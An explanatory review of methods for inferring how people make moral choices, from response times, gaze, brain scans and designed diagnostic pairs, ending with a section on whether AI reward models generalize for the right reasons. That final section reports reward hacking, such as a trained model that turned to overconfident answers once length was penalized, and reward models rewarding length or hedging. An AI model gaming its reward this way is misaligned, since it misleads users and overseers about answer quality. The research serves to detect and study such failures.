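Response times are less useful for identifying the rule when the rival rules all produce preferences that vary in strength. Someone who counts advantages, or who gives credit only for having any dependents, will also hesitate when the two patients score nearly the same under that rule. A recorded time also includes reading the profile and pressing the button, so an answer may be slow only because there was more to read.

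### Fast answers and intuitive answers

Moral psychologists have used response times mainly to test a theory that Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed in 2001. On this dual-process theory, an automatic emotional reaction favours deontological answers, such as refusing to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Slower, deliberate reasoning can override that reaction and produce a utilitarian answer. If the theory is right, utilitarian answers should take longer. Many researchers have also reasoned in reverse that any quick answer must be intuitive.

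In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed how that reasoning goes wrong. They had 25 people make 70 choices between a selfish division of money and a more generous one. Selfish choices typically took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took into account how strongly each person preferred one option. The difference was therefore not good evidence that selfishness is intuitive. Many of the generous options cost a lot and helped little, and people chose selfishly 64% of the time. In another game, the researchers could reproduce, remove or reverse a published difference in speed by changing the cost of being generous.

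In *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, Koop (2013) found much the same in moral dilemmas. When 91 students considered whether to harm someone directly for a greater good, their deontological answers took 3.6 seconds on average and their utilitarian answers 4.2. Koop then removed the dilemmas in which almost everybody refused. In the rest, both kinds of answer took about 4.2 seconds, so the original gap came from a few easy cases.

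Koop also recorded the path of the mouse as participants moved it from the bottom of the screen to "yes" or "no" in the upper corners. If people first feel that they must refuse and then overrule that feeling, the pointer should head towards "no" before turning towards "yes". It did not in either of two experiments, which is fairly good evidence against an override during the movement. However, participants had read all of the dilemma except the proposed action before the recording began, so some may already have guessed the action and overruled their first reaction.

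A contest between two roughly equal tendencies explains the response times better. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* analysed five data sets by treating dilemmas like questions in an ability test. Each dilemma has a "difficulty", each person has an "ability" to give utilitarian answers, and the gap between the two determines how likely a utilitarian answer is. People were slowest when the two matched and so both answers were equally likely. Baron and Gürçay (2015) point out in *Meta-analysis of response-time tests* that a fair comparison of how quickly people give each answer has to be made where both answers are equally likely.

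Rahal's results only partly fit this account. The most utilitarian participants were quick and looked at few facts, as it predicts for people with strong preferences. Strongly deontological participants were not significantly quicker than those with mixed views, but only nine people were in this group. They left the donation with the original child in more than 90% of their choices, while 52 people moved it that often.

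### Interrupting a decision

Gaze and timing come together in a version of the drift-diffusion model that gives extra weight to whatever the person is looking at. The drift towards the option in view is proportional to

value of the option in view − θ × value of the other option

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. In the first kidney example, patient A scores 2.9 and patient B 2.6. If θ is 0.5, the evidence moves towards A by 2.9 − 1.3 = 1.6 while the person looks at A, and towards B by 2.6 − 1.45 = 1.15 while she looks at B. Her decision could then depend on when somebody stops her.

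In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tried to stop people at such moments. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two answers on a screen, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". A computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, the answers vanished and the participant had to choose.

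If the timing made no difference, people would choose the target half the time. In the main experiment, 20 people chose it 58.2% of the time, and in a repetition, 21 others chose it 55.4% of the time. Nobody reported noticing that the prompt depended on their gaze. Pärnamets and colleagues concluded that they had changed people's moral decisions without giving them any new argument.

In 2018, Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley found that the way trials were excluded could make the timing seem to affect choices when it didn't. If a participant hadn't looked at both answers for long enough within three seconds, the prompt appeared anyway, and the original researchers left that trial out of the main analysis. Suppose a man's views are so firm that the timing has no effect on him. In 100 trials, he chooses the target 50 times and the other answer 50 times. In 20 of the trials where he chooses the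 other answer, he barely glances at the target and time runs out. Discarding those 20 leaves 80 trials, and he chose the target in 50 of them, or 62.5%.

Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that the figures fell to 53.8% and 53.3% when these trials were included, which was still significantly above chance. When Newell and Le Pelley ran the experiment themselves, the effect on moral judgments disappeared once they counted every trial.

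One possible reason is that their participants had firmer opinions about the statements. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) therefore tested 56 students on statements that had divided a pilot group almost evenly. (Spivey had also worked on the original study.) Students chose the target in 62.7% of the trials that met the gaze rule, but in only 20.2% of those that timed out, and in 52.3% of all trials. The overall figure was significantly above chance in a simple test, but not in an analysis that allowed for differences between students and between statements (p = .087).

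The first study in Ghaffari and Fiedler's *The Power of Attention* (2018) had the same selection problem, so they controlled what people saw in the second. They showed 100 participants the answers one at a time, in sequences copied from the gaze of people who had chosen freely. The answer participants saw last influenced their choice, but this effect accounted for at most about 11% of the link between attention and choice and changed choices by only 1.19% overall.

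Attention probably influences moral choices a little, at least when people are undecided. Most of the link seems to run the other way, with people looking more at an option they are already starting to prefer. So an eye-catching layout probably won't dictate people's answers. The same pattern limits what gaze can reveal about process fidelity, because a person's eyes may settle on patient A after she has done most of the weighing, whatever rule she used.

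### A quick answer and a second one

Two-response studies compare a person's early and later answers to the same problem. Participants first answer within a strict time limit, often while remembering a pattern of dots so that they have little attention left for reasoning. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like to answer.

In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found that people whose final answer to a moral dilemma was utilitarian had usually given the same answer at first. If utilitarian answers usually came from slowly correcting an emotional first reaction, most of these people would have started by refusing to sacrifice anybody. Like Koop's mouse paths, this finding is evidence against that account.

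Answers that change can show when a second stage of thinking made a difference. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, 40 people solved reasoning problems, not moral ones, and rated how right their first answer felt. The average rating was 3.9 for answers they later changed and 5.4 for those they kept. They spent about 20 seconds rethinking the answers they changed and 11 seconds on the others.

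A person's answer can stay the same while her decision process changes. A volunteer choosing which of two patients should get a kidney might first pick patient A because A has waited longer, then consider everything else and still pick A. With enough pairs of patients, a researcher could fit one model to her first answers, given under a time limit, and another to her final ones. If dependents had a weight only in the second model, they probably began to affect her decision late. But the time limit may force her to use a simpler rule than she would choose for herself, and having committed to an answer may make her reluctant to change it. A comparison group that answers only once, without a time limit, would help to detect that reluctance.

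### Inferring thoughts from brain activity

Brain scans seem to offer a more direct view of the process. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by several seconds. Koop summarises findings by Greene and colleagues, who scanned people considering moral dilemmas. Dilemmas about harming someone directly produced a stronger emotional response than other dilemmas. When people went against that response, the scans showed more activity in regions associated with cognitive control, including the anterior cingulate cortex.

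It is a reverse inference to conclude from this that people felt an emotional pull and then overrode it. A reverse inference goes from an active brain region to a mental process, and it can fail because one region can take part in many processes. *When fixing problems kills personal development* gives the anterior cingulate as the classic example. Early studies linked it to conflict between responses, and many researchers then took its activity as a sign of conflict. Later work found that mental or physical effort activates the same area without conflict.

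As with endorsements, how strongly such activity supports an inference depends on how often it occurs when the inference is wrong. If a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve conflict and 60% of tasks that don't, seeing the activity raises the probability of conflict from 50% to only 57%. If the region were active in only 10% of tasks without conflict, the probability would rise to 89%. Reverse inference can therefore be valid, but it requires a region that is fairly specific to one process.

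Brain injuries provide better evidence that a region matters. Koop notes that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, give more utilitarian answers than others. That suggests the area contributes to the usual reluctance to cause harm, but it doesn't show when during the decision this happens. Scans are too slow to show this either, since an emotional reaction and deliberate reasoning would look much the same whether they happened together or one after the other.

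It would be harder still to tell which rule someone uses to combine the information. Someone who adds up points for two patients and someone who works down a list both read numbers, compare them and hold the results in mind. Before using a scan to decide which rule a volunteer follows, researchers would have to teach some people to add and others to use a list, scan both groups as they judge the same pairs of patients, and show that they could tell the groups apart from the scans.

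## Which choices can tell rival models apart?

Ordinary choices can also show which rule a person follows, if the researcher picks the questions for that purpose. The kidney studies mostly drew patients' features at random, and sensible rules agree on most random pairs of patients. A researcher can instead fit two models to a person's choices, have a computer search for pairs on which the models disagree, and write down each model's predictions before asking the person to choose.

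### Searching for disagreement

Rules A and B both give a patient 0.25 points per year of life gained. Rule A adds a point for each dependent, while rule B adds a single point if the patient has any. If patients can have up to five dependents and gain from 1 to 25 whole years, there are 150 possible patients and 11,175 pairs, so a computer can check every pair.

A pair of patients needs more than a large difference in dependents to tell the two rules apart. Suppose X has five dependents, Y has one, and both would gain the same number of years. Rule A gives X a 98% chance of getting the kidney, and rule B gives X a 50% chance. If the woman picks X, her answer fits both rules fairly well. Giving Y eight extra years makes rule B favour Y as strongly as rule A favours X, so either answer is evidence for one rule over the other.

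| Dependents of X and Y | Extra years for Y | Chance of X, rule A | Chance of X, rule B | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.04 bits |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| 4 and 1 | 6 | 82% | 18% | 0.31 bits |
| 5 and 1 | 8 | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

The last column shows how much, on average, an answer would reduce uncertainty about which rule is right if both rules start out equally likely. A reduction of one bit would settle the question.

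Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, used this measure to compare three formulas for how quickly people forget a list of words. A computer chose the three most informative delays between 1 and 40 seconds, updated each formula's odds after each participant, and chose new delays for the next. Each of the four experiments tested five people. Two strongly supported the same formula, at probabilities of 89% and over 99%, and two were inconclusive. In one inconclusive experiment, the first participant's results favoured one formula and the second's favoured another. A researcher who wants to know how one woman decides should therefore update the odds using her answers alone.

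The search also has to allow for uncertainty about the fitted weights, because a pair that separates two models at their best-fitting weights may not separate them at slightly different ones. *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices*, a study of how effort and delay reduce the value of a reward, handled this by simulating nine people under each of three models, from those who barely minded the effort or delay to those who minded it a lot. The study kept choices that helped to tell at least two of the models apart for at least two of the simulated people, and left out choices with an obvious answer.

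### What ten answers are worth

Suppose the researcher thinks rules A and B are equally likely and asks the woman about ten diagnostic pairs. Whichever rule she uses, she follows it 80% of the time, roughly as in the third row of the table. Each answer that fits rule A is then four times as likely under rule A as under rule B, and the reverse holds for answers that fit rule B:

new odds on rule A = old odds × 4^(answers fitting A − answers fitting B)

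If eight answers fit rule A and two fit rule B, the odds in favor of rule A rise from even to 4,096 to 1. A split of seven to three raises them to 256 to 1, six to four raises them to 16 to 1, and five to five leaves them even. If she follows rule A, there is a 97% chance that at least six answers will fit it. Ten well-chosen questions can therefore be enough to tell the two rules apart, while hundreds of random ones might not be.

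The calculation assumes that each answer is independent evidence, so the ten pairs shouldn't be so similar that she can just repeat her earlier answers. It also compares only the two rules. If eight of her ten answers match rule A, the full set favours rule A over rule B by 4,096 to 1, but over tossing a coin by only 7 to 1.

Writing the predictions down first prevents the researcher from reinterpreting the rules afterwards. If the woman picks Y when rule A predicted X, she may have weighted years more heavily than the model did, but that is a new hypothesis and has to be tested on new pairs.

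### Changing one feature at a time

A researcher can also vary one feature of a pair and hold the others fixed. Suppose Y has no dependents and would gain 16 years, while X would gain 8 years and has zero to four dependents. The table adds two other rules. One is a list that puts dependents first and years gained second, and the other counts how many features favour each patient.

| Dependents of X | Rule A: chance of X | Rule B: chance of X | List headed by dependents | Count of features |
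|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | Y | Y |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | X | tie |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | X | tie |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | X | tie |
| 4 | 88% | 27% | X | tie |

Under rule A, X's chances keep rising with each added dependent, while under the other three rules only the first dependent makes a difference. The series therefore shows how a person treats dependents, but it may not reveal the combination rule. Repeating the series with a different gap in years helps identify that rule. When X has a dependent, increasing X's gain from 8 years to 12 raises X's chance under rule B from 27% to 50%. The list still picks X and the count still produces a tie, because neither depends on the size of the gap.

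Changing one detail in a patient's profile may also change what participants assume about the patient's other traits. They may assume that a patient with four dependents is younger than a patient with none, and a participant who cares about age might choose based on that assumption. Stating each patient's age would reduce this risk.

### Going beyond the original range

Some rules agree on every pair in the original data and differ only on patients outside its range. A weighted sum matched the choices of the woman who puts waiting time first by giving 6 points per year of waiting, 3 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life gained. It matched them because no patient had more than three dependents. Suppose A has waited five years and has no dependents, B has waited three years and has five, and both would gain the same number of years of life. The woman picks A, but the sum gives B a lead of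 3 points and predicts B with 95% probability.

If she picks A, that particular sum is probably wrong, but she might still be adding points. A sum with 10 points per year of waiting would also favor A. The researcher could offer B eight dependents, then twelve, and each time she still picked A, the sum would need more weight on waiting time to match her choices. With enough weight, the sum and the strict list would make the same choices for any patient a hospital is likely to see, and only response times or a board of closed boxes could tell them apart. If she reliably picks B, she isn't following a strict list headed by waiting time, at least for patients like these.

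### Testing a property that many rules share

Some tests can tell rival models apart whatever a person's weights are. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, looked for properties that every rule in one family must have and that rules in another family can violate. He was testing rules that go down a list of features and stop at the first difference that is large enough. His participants chose between gambles, but three of his tests also apply easily to choices about kidneys.

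Researchers can test *priority dominance* by checking whether anything overturns a decision that the first feature has settled. If a woman considers waiting time first and the difference is large enough for her to stop there, no number of dependents should change her mind.

The test of *integration* is whether two changes that are each too small to reverse a choice can reverse it together. In one possible case, using the weights from the first kidney example (0.2 per year of waiting, 0.9 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life gained), A has waited seven years and B has waited one.

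| Change to B | A's lead | Weighted sum favours | List headed by waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 | A | A |
| one more dependent | 0.3 | A | A |
| ten more years gained | 0.2 | A | A |
| both | −0.7 | B | A |

A person who switches only in the last row is combining features, but not necessarily by adding weighted points. Someone who counts favourable features could also switch there. Several of these leads are small, so the researcher would have to repeat each row many times, with different patients, to tell a real reversal from wavering.

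The test of *interaction* is whether changing a feature that both patients share can reverse the choice. It can't in any sum that scores each feature separately, because the shared feature cancels out. The model that Cousins and colleagues fitted to participant P4 implies that years gained matter only for patients without dependents. If that is right, P4 should favour the patient who gains more years when neither patient has dependents, but not when both do. If P4 reliably chooses this way, no such sum can fit those choices, whatever its weights.

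Birnbaum found that people systematically violated priority dominance, that most of them combined features, and that for most of them probabilities and prizes interacted. Very few had the circular preferences predicted by the priority heuristic, the best-known rule in the family. *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?* also tested the priority heuristic, using gambles chosen to be diagnostic, and found that its predictions conflicted with people's choices, decision times and information search. Together, these results are strong evidence against priority lists as a general account of how people choose gambles. Some people may still use a list when deciding who gets a kidney, because a principle such as "longest wait first" has a moral appeal that no rule for gambles has.

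A researcher can test whether the woman's choices satisfy the first of Cousins and colleagues' axioms, that the order of presentation makes no difference, by showing her some pairs twice in the same positions and others twice with the patients swapped. If she reverses her choice on 10% of the identical pairs and 30% of the swapped ones, position is affecting her choices, and no model that only scores patients can describe how she decides. The researcher can also rearrange the features within a profile. If whichever feature is at the top becomes decisive, she is following the order on the screen rather than her own order of priorities. Cousins and colleagues suggest that axioms are easier for people to understand than whole models, so a researcher could also ask a volunteer whether she thinks her choices should satisfy them.

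### Crossing consequences with norms

Moral psychologists have designed sets of dilemmas with a similar aim, because a single dilemma can't separate the possible explanations for a choice. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be following a norm against killing, or may just prefer not to act. Someone who agrees may care about the five, or may not much mind killing.

Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, adds cases in which the harm would achieve very little. It estimates a tendency to go by consequences, U, and a tendency to reject harm when consequences don't decide the answer, D:

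- chance of rejecting harm that does little good = U + (1 − U) × D
- chance of rejecting harm that does great good = (1 − U) × D

Someone who rejects 86% of the first kind and 56% of the second has a U of 0.86 − 0.56 = 0.30 and a D of 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. But D still combines respect for a norm with a general reluctance to act. In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues separated the two with the CNI model, whose parameters represent consequences (C), norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). They added dilemmas in which the norm requires action because someone else is about to cause the harm and the participant can stop it.

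In the model, a person answers according to consequences with probability C. Otherwise, she answers according to the norm with probability N. If she does neither, she favours inaction with probability I. The chance that she acts without regard to consequences or the norm is therefore G = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I). The table below shows the model's predictions for the four types of dilemma. Its last column uses invented values of 0.3 for C, 0.5 for N and 0.6 for I.

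| What acting would do | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Chance of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill one to save five | acting | not acting | C + G | 44% |
| kill one to spare five mild discomfort | not acting | not acting | G | 14% |
| stop a killing that would spare five mild discomfort | acting | acting | C + (1 − C) × N + G | 79% |
| stop a killing that would save five | not acting | acting | (1 − C) × N + G | 49% |

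This is the same person as before, since she refuses to act in 56% of the first type and 86% of the second. Her D of 0.80 is the sum of 0.50 for the norm and 0.30 for inaction.

The table also contains a test of the model. The first two rows differ by C, and so do the last two, so the two differences should be equal. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, argue there is little reason to expect this. The model assumes that consequences are equally likely to determine the answer whether five lives or a trivial gain is at stake. It also assumes that a norm has the same force when it forbids an act as when it requires a person to stop one. Their data violated both assumptions.

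Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin also criticised the dilemmas, pointing out that stopping the harm sometimes meant overruling a colleague or a superior, so participants might hesitate for fear of causing offence or inviting retaliation. Others object that a process in the CNI model always determines the answer once it is active. The model can't represent someone who is torn between consequences and moral norms, because consequences decide the answer whenever they come into play.

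The tree puts consequences first, but these choices can't show that people do, which is a further difficulty for process fidelity. In the example, the person answers according to consequences 30% of the time, the norm 35% and neither 35%. A tree that checks the norm first, with probability 0.35, and then consequences, with probability 0.46, produces the same three shares and the same four predictions. The parameters measure how much each consideration influences the answers, but the order of the branches is an assumption.

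### Conflict and argument

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's answer to these criticisms is the CNIS conflict model. The S stands for an option to skip a dilemma, and the extra data allow C and N to differ between types of dilemma. When consequences and the norm point the same way, the model works like the earlier tree. When they clash, the person may detect the conflict and either resolve it or skip:

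chance of skipping = Con × (1 − Res) + (1 − Con) × (1 − C) × (1 − N) × S

Con is the chance of detecting the conflict, Res is the chance of resolving it, and S is the chance of skipping when neither consideration applies. If she resolves the conflict, she decides by the consequences with probability C / (C + N). With a C of 0.3 and an N of 0.5, that is 37.5%, whereas in the CNI model she would always decide by the consequences once they were active.

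They also tried to find out what participants would stand by on reflection. In their first experiment, 787 people judged 12 dilemmas and then another 12 a week later. In one session the victim's death was the means of saving the others, and in the other it was a foreseen side effect. Participants then saw pairs of fictional participants who had answered in opposite ways and criticised each other. The real participants said whether each criticism was compelling and chose whose work deserved approval. On the platform they were using, approval determines who gets paid.

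The answers sorted people into four groups:

- 54% sided with the person who rejected the sacrifice in both versions.
- 22% sided with the person who accepted it in both.
- 10% rejected it as a means but accepted it as a side effect.
- 14% had no strong leaning on the sacrifice but thought that people are obliged to make personal sacrifices for distant strangers.

Knowing a person's group improved the model's estimated ability to predict new choices. The groups' parameters also differed much as one would expect. C was higher among those who accepted the sacrifice, and N was higher among those who rejected it.

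Choices alone could not have shown where people's behaviour differs from their considered views. Only the 10% group endorsed a moral difference between means and side effects, yet the difference affected choices in all four groups. The task also seems a better way to find out people's considered views than asking them to name their principles, because they only have to react to arguments.

However, the groups and the choices that agreed with them were not fully independent. Participants judged the arguments just after answering the same sort of dilemma, so they may have sided with whoever gave the same answer. The arguments in the first session could also have influenced the choices in the second.

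Two further experiments tested whether the conflict parameter measures conflict. In one, with 1,013 people, the researchers either discouraged or encouraged skipping a dilemma when arguments on both sides came to mind. People skipped 2% of the conflicting dilemmas when discouraged and 13% when encouraged, and the change appeared mainly in Res, as predicted. Participants also rated how torn they felt. The difference in these ratings between conflicting and other dilemmas correlated with Con at .13 when skipping was discouraged and .34 when it was encouraged. Both correlations are modest, but when people rarely skip, there is little data for estimating each person's conflict.

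In the last experiment, 605 people answered dilemmas with or without the option to skip. Those who could skip were more confident in the definite answers they gave to conflicting dilemmas, which suggests that forced choices include some that people would rather not make. The CNI model did not reproduce the average answers even in the two-option format it was designed for. The conflict model reproduced the averages in the three-option format, but not all of the variation between people.

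### What designed choices can miss

A diagnostic pair can distinguish only between models that researchers have thought of. Suppose a man gives one point for a first dependent, half a point for a second, a quarter for a third and an eighth for a fourth. When X has four dependents, Y has one and Y would gain six more years, he picks X about 35% of the time. In ten such pairs, he would typically pick Y seven times, and the odds would favour rule B by 256 to 1. The researcher would conclude that he ignores additional dependents, although he counts every one. Tests of general properties reduce this problem because they can rule out whole families of rules, but they don't identify which remaining rule is right.

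Automated searches have the same limitation. The system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* widens the set of rivals by writing its own theories as computer programs, and it proposes experiments to separate them. But its researchers fixed the task in advance as a series of at most 100 choices between two products, so it can't find a difference that only another kind of task would reveal. Adaptive methods also depend on what the modeller believes at the start, a problem that Sloman, Cavagnaro and colleagues examine in *How to know what you should know*. If the modeller starts out believing that dependents hardly matter, the search may never include questions about them.

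The choices that best tell models apart can also be the strangest. In simulations of people learning which options pay off, *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) found that the best designs for separating models used options that always or never paid, contrary to the researchers' intuitions. Simulated people don't find such designs odd, but a volunteer choosing who should get a kidney may stop and think if she sees a patient with five dependents after forty patients with at most one each. If she normally works down a list of features, she might weigh them all together for that choice. The researcher can hide the diagnostic pairs among ordinary ones, start with pairs where the models disagree more mildly, and check whether she takes unusually long over the diagnostic pairs.

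Inconsistent answers, which are most common on close calls, make the result even less clear. If the woman follows her rule only 60% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds by 1.5 rather than 4, and the researcher needs about a hundred pairs instead of ten to learn as much. If her rule changes partway through, the combined result may match neither the old rule nor the new one.

### Letting the person propose the rival

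A self-report can suggest the missing rival model. The man who gives less weight to each additional dependent might say, "A second child counts, but not as much as the first." Without having to believe him, the researcher can treat his remark as a third rule and look for pairs that separate it from rules A and B. Separating it from rule A is fairly easy. But with up to four dependents, the best pair for separating it from rule B has about a 60% chance of X being chosen under one rule and 40% under the other, so that comparison also needs about a hundred pairs.

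Reports can also suggest rules that no standard model contains. A volunteer might say that she would never give a kidney to somebody who would gain less than five years, whatever else was true of them. A weighted sum cannot represent such a veto. The researcher can test it by offering her a patient with many dependents and a long wait who would gain six years, then five, then four. If she chose the patient much less often as soon as the gain fell below five years, that would support her account. A gradual decline would suggest that her rule was really a strong preference.

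Once a participant has stated a rule, she may start following it to appear consistent. It is safer to collect her choices on a wide range of patients first, ask for her rule before analysing those choices, and then check how well the rule predicts them. If the researcher has to construct new pairs to test the rule, waiting a few days and including plenty of ordinary pairs in between should help.

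The researcher can use other volunteers' stated rules as a baseline, as earlier studies used observers' guesses. If the woman's rule predicts her choices better than those rules and the fitted model do on pairs where their predictions differ, she has told the researcher something about her decisions that the original choices had not shown.

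## How can we check that an AI value model generalizes for the right reasons?

A value model is an AI model trained on human judgments to score actions or answers as better or worse. Developers often use one to train another AI system, by rewarding whatever scores highly. For language models, the usual kind is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the model's scores to those choices, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. The models in the kidney studies used a short list of features, but a reward model processes the whole text, so anything that happens to accompany the answers people prefer can raise a score.

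Suppose a hospital trains a value model on a committee member's choices between patients described in written notes. She favours patients with dependents. Their notes tend to be longer because they describe the family, so a model that gave longer notes higher scores would match many of her choices, which researchers call shortcut learning. The model would go wrong when a patient without dependents had a long note about something else.

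Training data may not prevent a model from generalizing for the wrong reasons. Suppose every training pair sets a patient with dependents and a long note against a patient with neither. If the model gives *d* points for dependents and *l* points for a long note, the first patient leads by *d* + *l*. A person's choices between these patients can determine that sum but not how it divides between *d* and *l*. If a new pair sets a patient with dependents and a short note against one with no dependents and a long note, the first patient's lead is *d* − *l*, which the earlier choices don't determine.

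| Points for dependents | Points for a long note | Chance of choosing the patient with dependents, training pairs | Same chance, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

More training pairs of the same kind would not help, since all four models fit them equally well.

Real reward models pick up such features. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model's preferences already correlated with answer length at .34. The researchers then trained a version of it on pairs in which the favoured answer was more polite. The polite answers also contained 37% more hedging words, and the correlation between the model's preferences and hedging rose from .07 to .26 after training, though nobody had set out to reward hedging. *SteerRM* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which many reward models did little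 better than chance in a hard setting that controlled for style.

### Why her approval would not reveal a shortcut

The hospital might ask the committee member to review the model's verdicts. On cases like those in the training data, a model that scores dependents and a model that scores length both make the same choices she does. She would be about as likely to approve of either, so her approval would be little evidence of which one the hospital has. A written summary has the same weakness, because she would recognise "You give priority to patients with dependents" as true of herself whichever model the hospital had.

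Even if she knew exactly what she responds to, she couldn't tell the hospital what the model responds to, because she sees only its output. The film experiment also showed that people can prefer one summary of their values even when it predicts their choices no better than another. She could expose the shortcut if the hospital showed her cases in which length no longer predicted dependents, but the evidence would then come from her choices in those cases, not from her approval of the model.

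Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss the problem, even after someone has tried to fix it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model learned to raise its score another way, by giving overconfident answers. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the length penalty, so the penalty was responsible.

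Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the original test answers can distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that shifts it elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the tester knows the true value of every test answer, because a language model trained to score well produces different answers, and the new bias may appear only in the model's answers. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it worked. They recommend examining the trained model's output and tracking several features at once, such as length, confidence and flattery.

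### Pairing a value with a style, then separating them

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) show a language model a series of choices by one user, in which a deep value and a shallow preference always go together. The model then has to predict a choice in which they conflict. They define a deep value as something people would want to want on reflection, such as justice. A shallow preference is a simple liking, such as for formal language.

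In one example, a user is choosing between AI tools for reviewing legal contracts.

| Stage | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks option 1) | avoids harming people; adapts to the user | corrects past errors; behaves the same for everyone |
| Test | avoids harming people; behaves the same for everyone | corrects past errors; adapts to the user |

In the test, a model that predicts option 1 has followed the value, and one that predicts option 2 has followed the style, which is the shallow preference. The Deep Value Generalization Rate is the share of predictions that follow the value. It is 1 if the model always follows the value and 0 if it always follows the shallow preference.

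Six of the deep values were duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including keeping promises and making up for past wrongs. The other five were social values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as tradition and security. A language model generated 38 contrasts for the shallow preferences, and the researchers kept 20 based on people's ratings of how shallow, neutral and widely applicable each was. They combined the values and preferences in 400 ways across eight settings, including healthcare and finance. Each model answered 12,000 test questions, with 5, 20 or 40 examples given before each question.

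Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta had an average rate of 0.30, and all scored below 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. Giving 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, as the arithmetic above suggests, because the extra examples didn't separate the two explanations. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The rate also varied by value, reaching 0.51 when the user favoured tradition.

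Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three checks with people:

- On a scale from −2 (deep value) to 2 (shallow preference), people gave the deep values an average of −0.98 and the candidate shallow preferences 0.34.
- When the researchers told people which value a user put first, they predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials.
- When the researchers described the value and style behind each option, people matched the descriptions to the options in 98% of 210 trials.

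These checks show that the options expressed what they were meant to, but none of them asked people to do the models' task of working out from the examples what the user cared about. This matters for interpreting the 0.30 because the examples support both explanations equally. Somebody who has picked the adaptive, harmless tool forty times might care most about adaptability. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rate.

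So the rate is better read as a measure of which way the models lean than of how often they err. When the evidence was evenly balanced, these models usually chose by style. Telling them to choose by the deeper value raised the rate only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the written reasoning often focused on surface features. Yet the models did well on the checks designed for people, where the instructions named the values. They could recognise a value in an option but rarely inferred it from a pattern of choices.

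The benchmark also tests what an already trained language model infers from examples in its prompt, which may differ from what a value model learns when training changes its weights. No model in the study is newer than April 2025, so current ones may lean differently. The design will stay useful longer than the number, because a researcher can apply it to any value model by listing what accompanied the value in training and building cases that separate the value from those things.

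### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdicts

Some reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can score both. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a dataset in which experts had compared two answers and explained their preference. They split each explanation into three to seven points. A model then listed its five most important reasons, and a second language model matched these one to one with the experts' points. The score is the share of the experts' points that the model's list covered.

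One case involved advertisements limited to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer that the expert preferred. The expert had noted, among other things, that the rejected answer broke the limit and never named the product. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the expert's four points, while those o3-mini gave covered none. Instead, o3-mini cited the preferred answer's emojis and a heading that described its ads as under 100 characters, without mentioning their actual length.

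Across 19 models, even the best covered only about 40% of the experts' points. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy on verdicts, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. Training on verdicts alone made reasons worse, cutting one model's coverage from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the researchers rewarded the model only for a correct verdict with matching reasons, its coverage rose to 37%. Models trained this way were also more accurate on two other benchmarks, one of which tests for bias towards style. But coverage on creative writing rose by only about one percentage point, so better reasons in one field may not carry over to another.

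A separate team at Alibaba reported a similar mismatch in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Flawed reasons accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This hardly ever happened on math problems, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number. When there are only two answers to choose from, even a wrong method will often pick the right one.

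The same team had language models judge whether a written critique was sound, using 49 cases with known answers. Gemini was right in 73% of cases when it judged the critique directly, and in 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. People's reasons are therefore useful as a standard for comparison, even though nobody has shown that those reasons caused their judgments.

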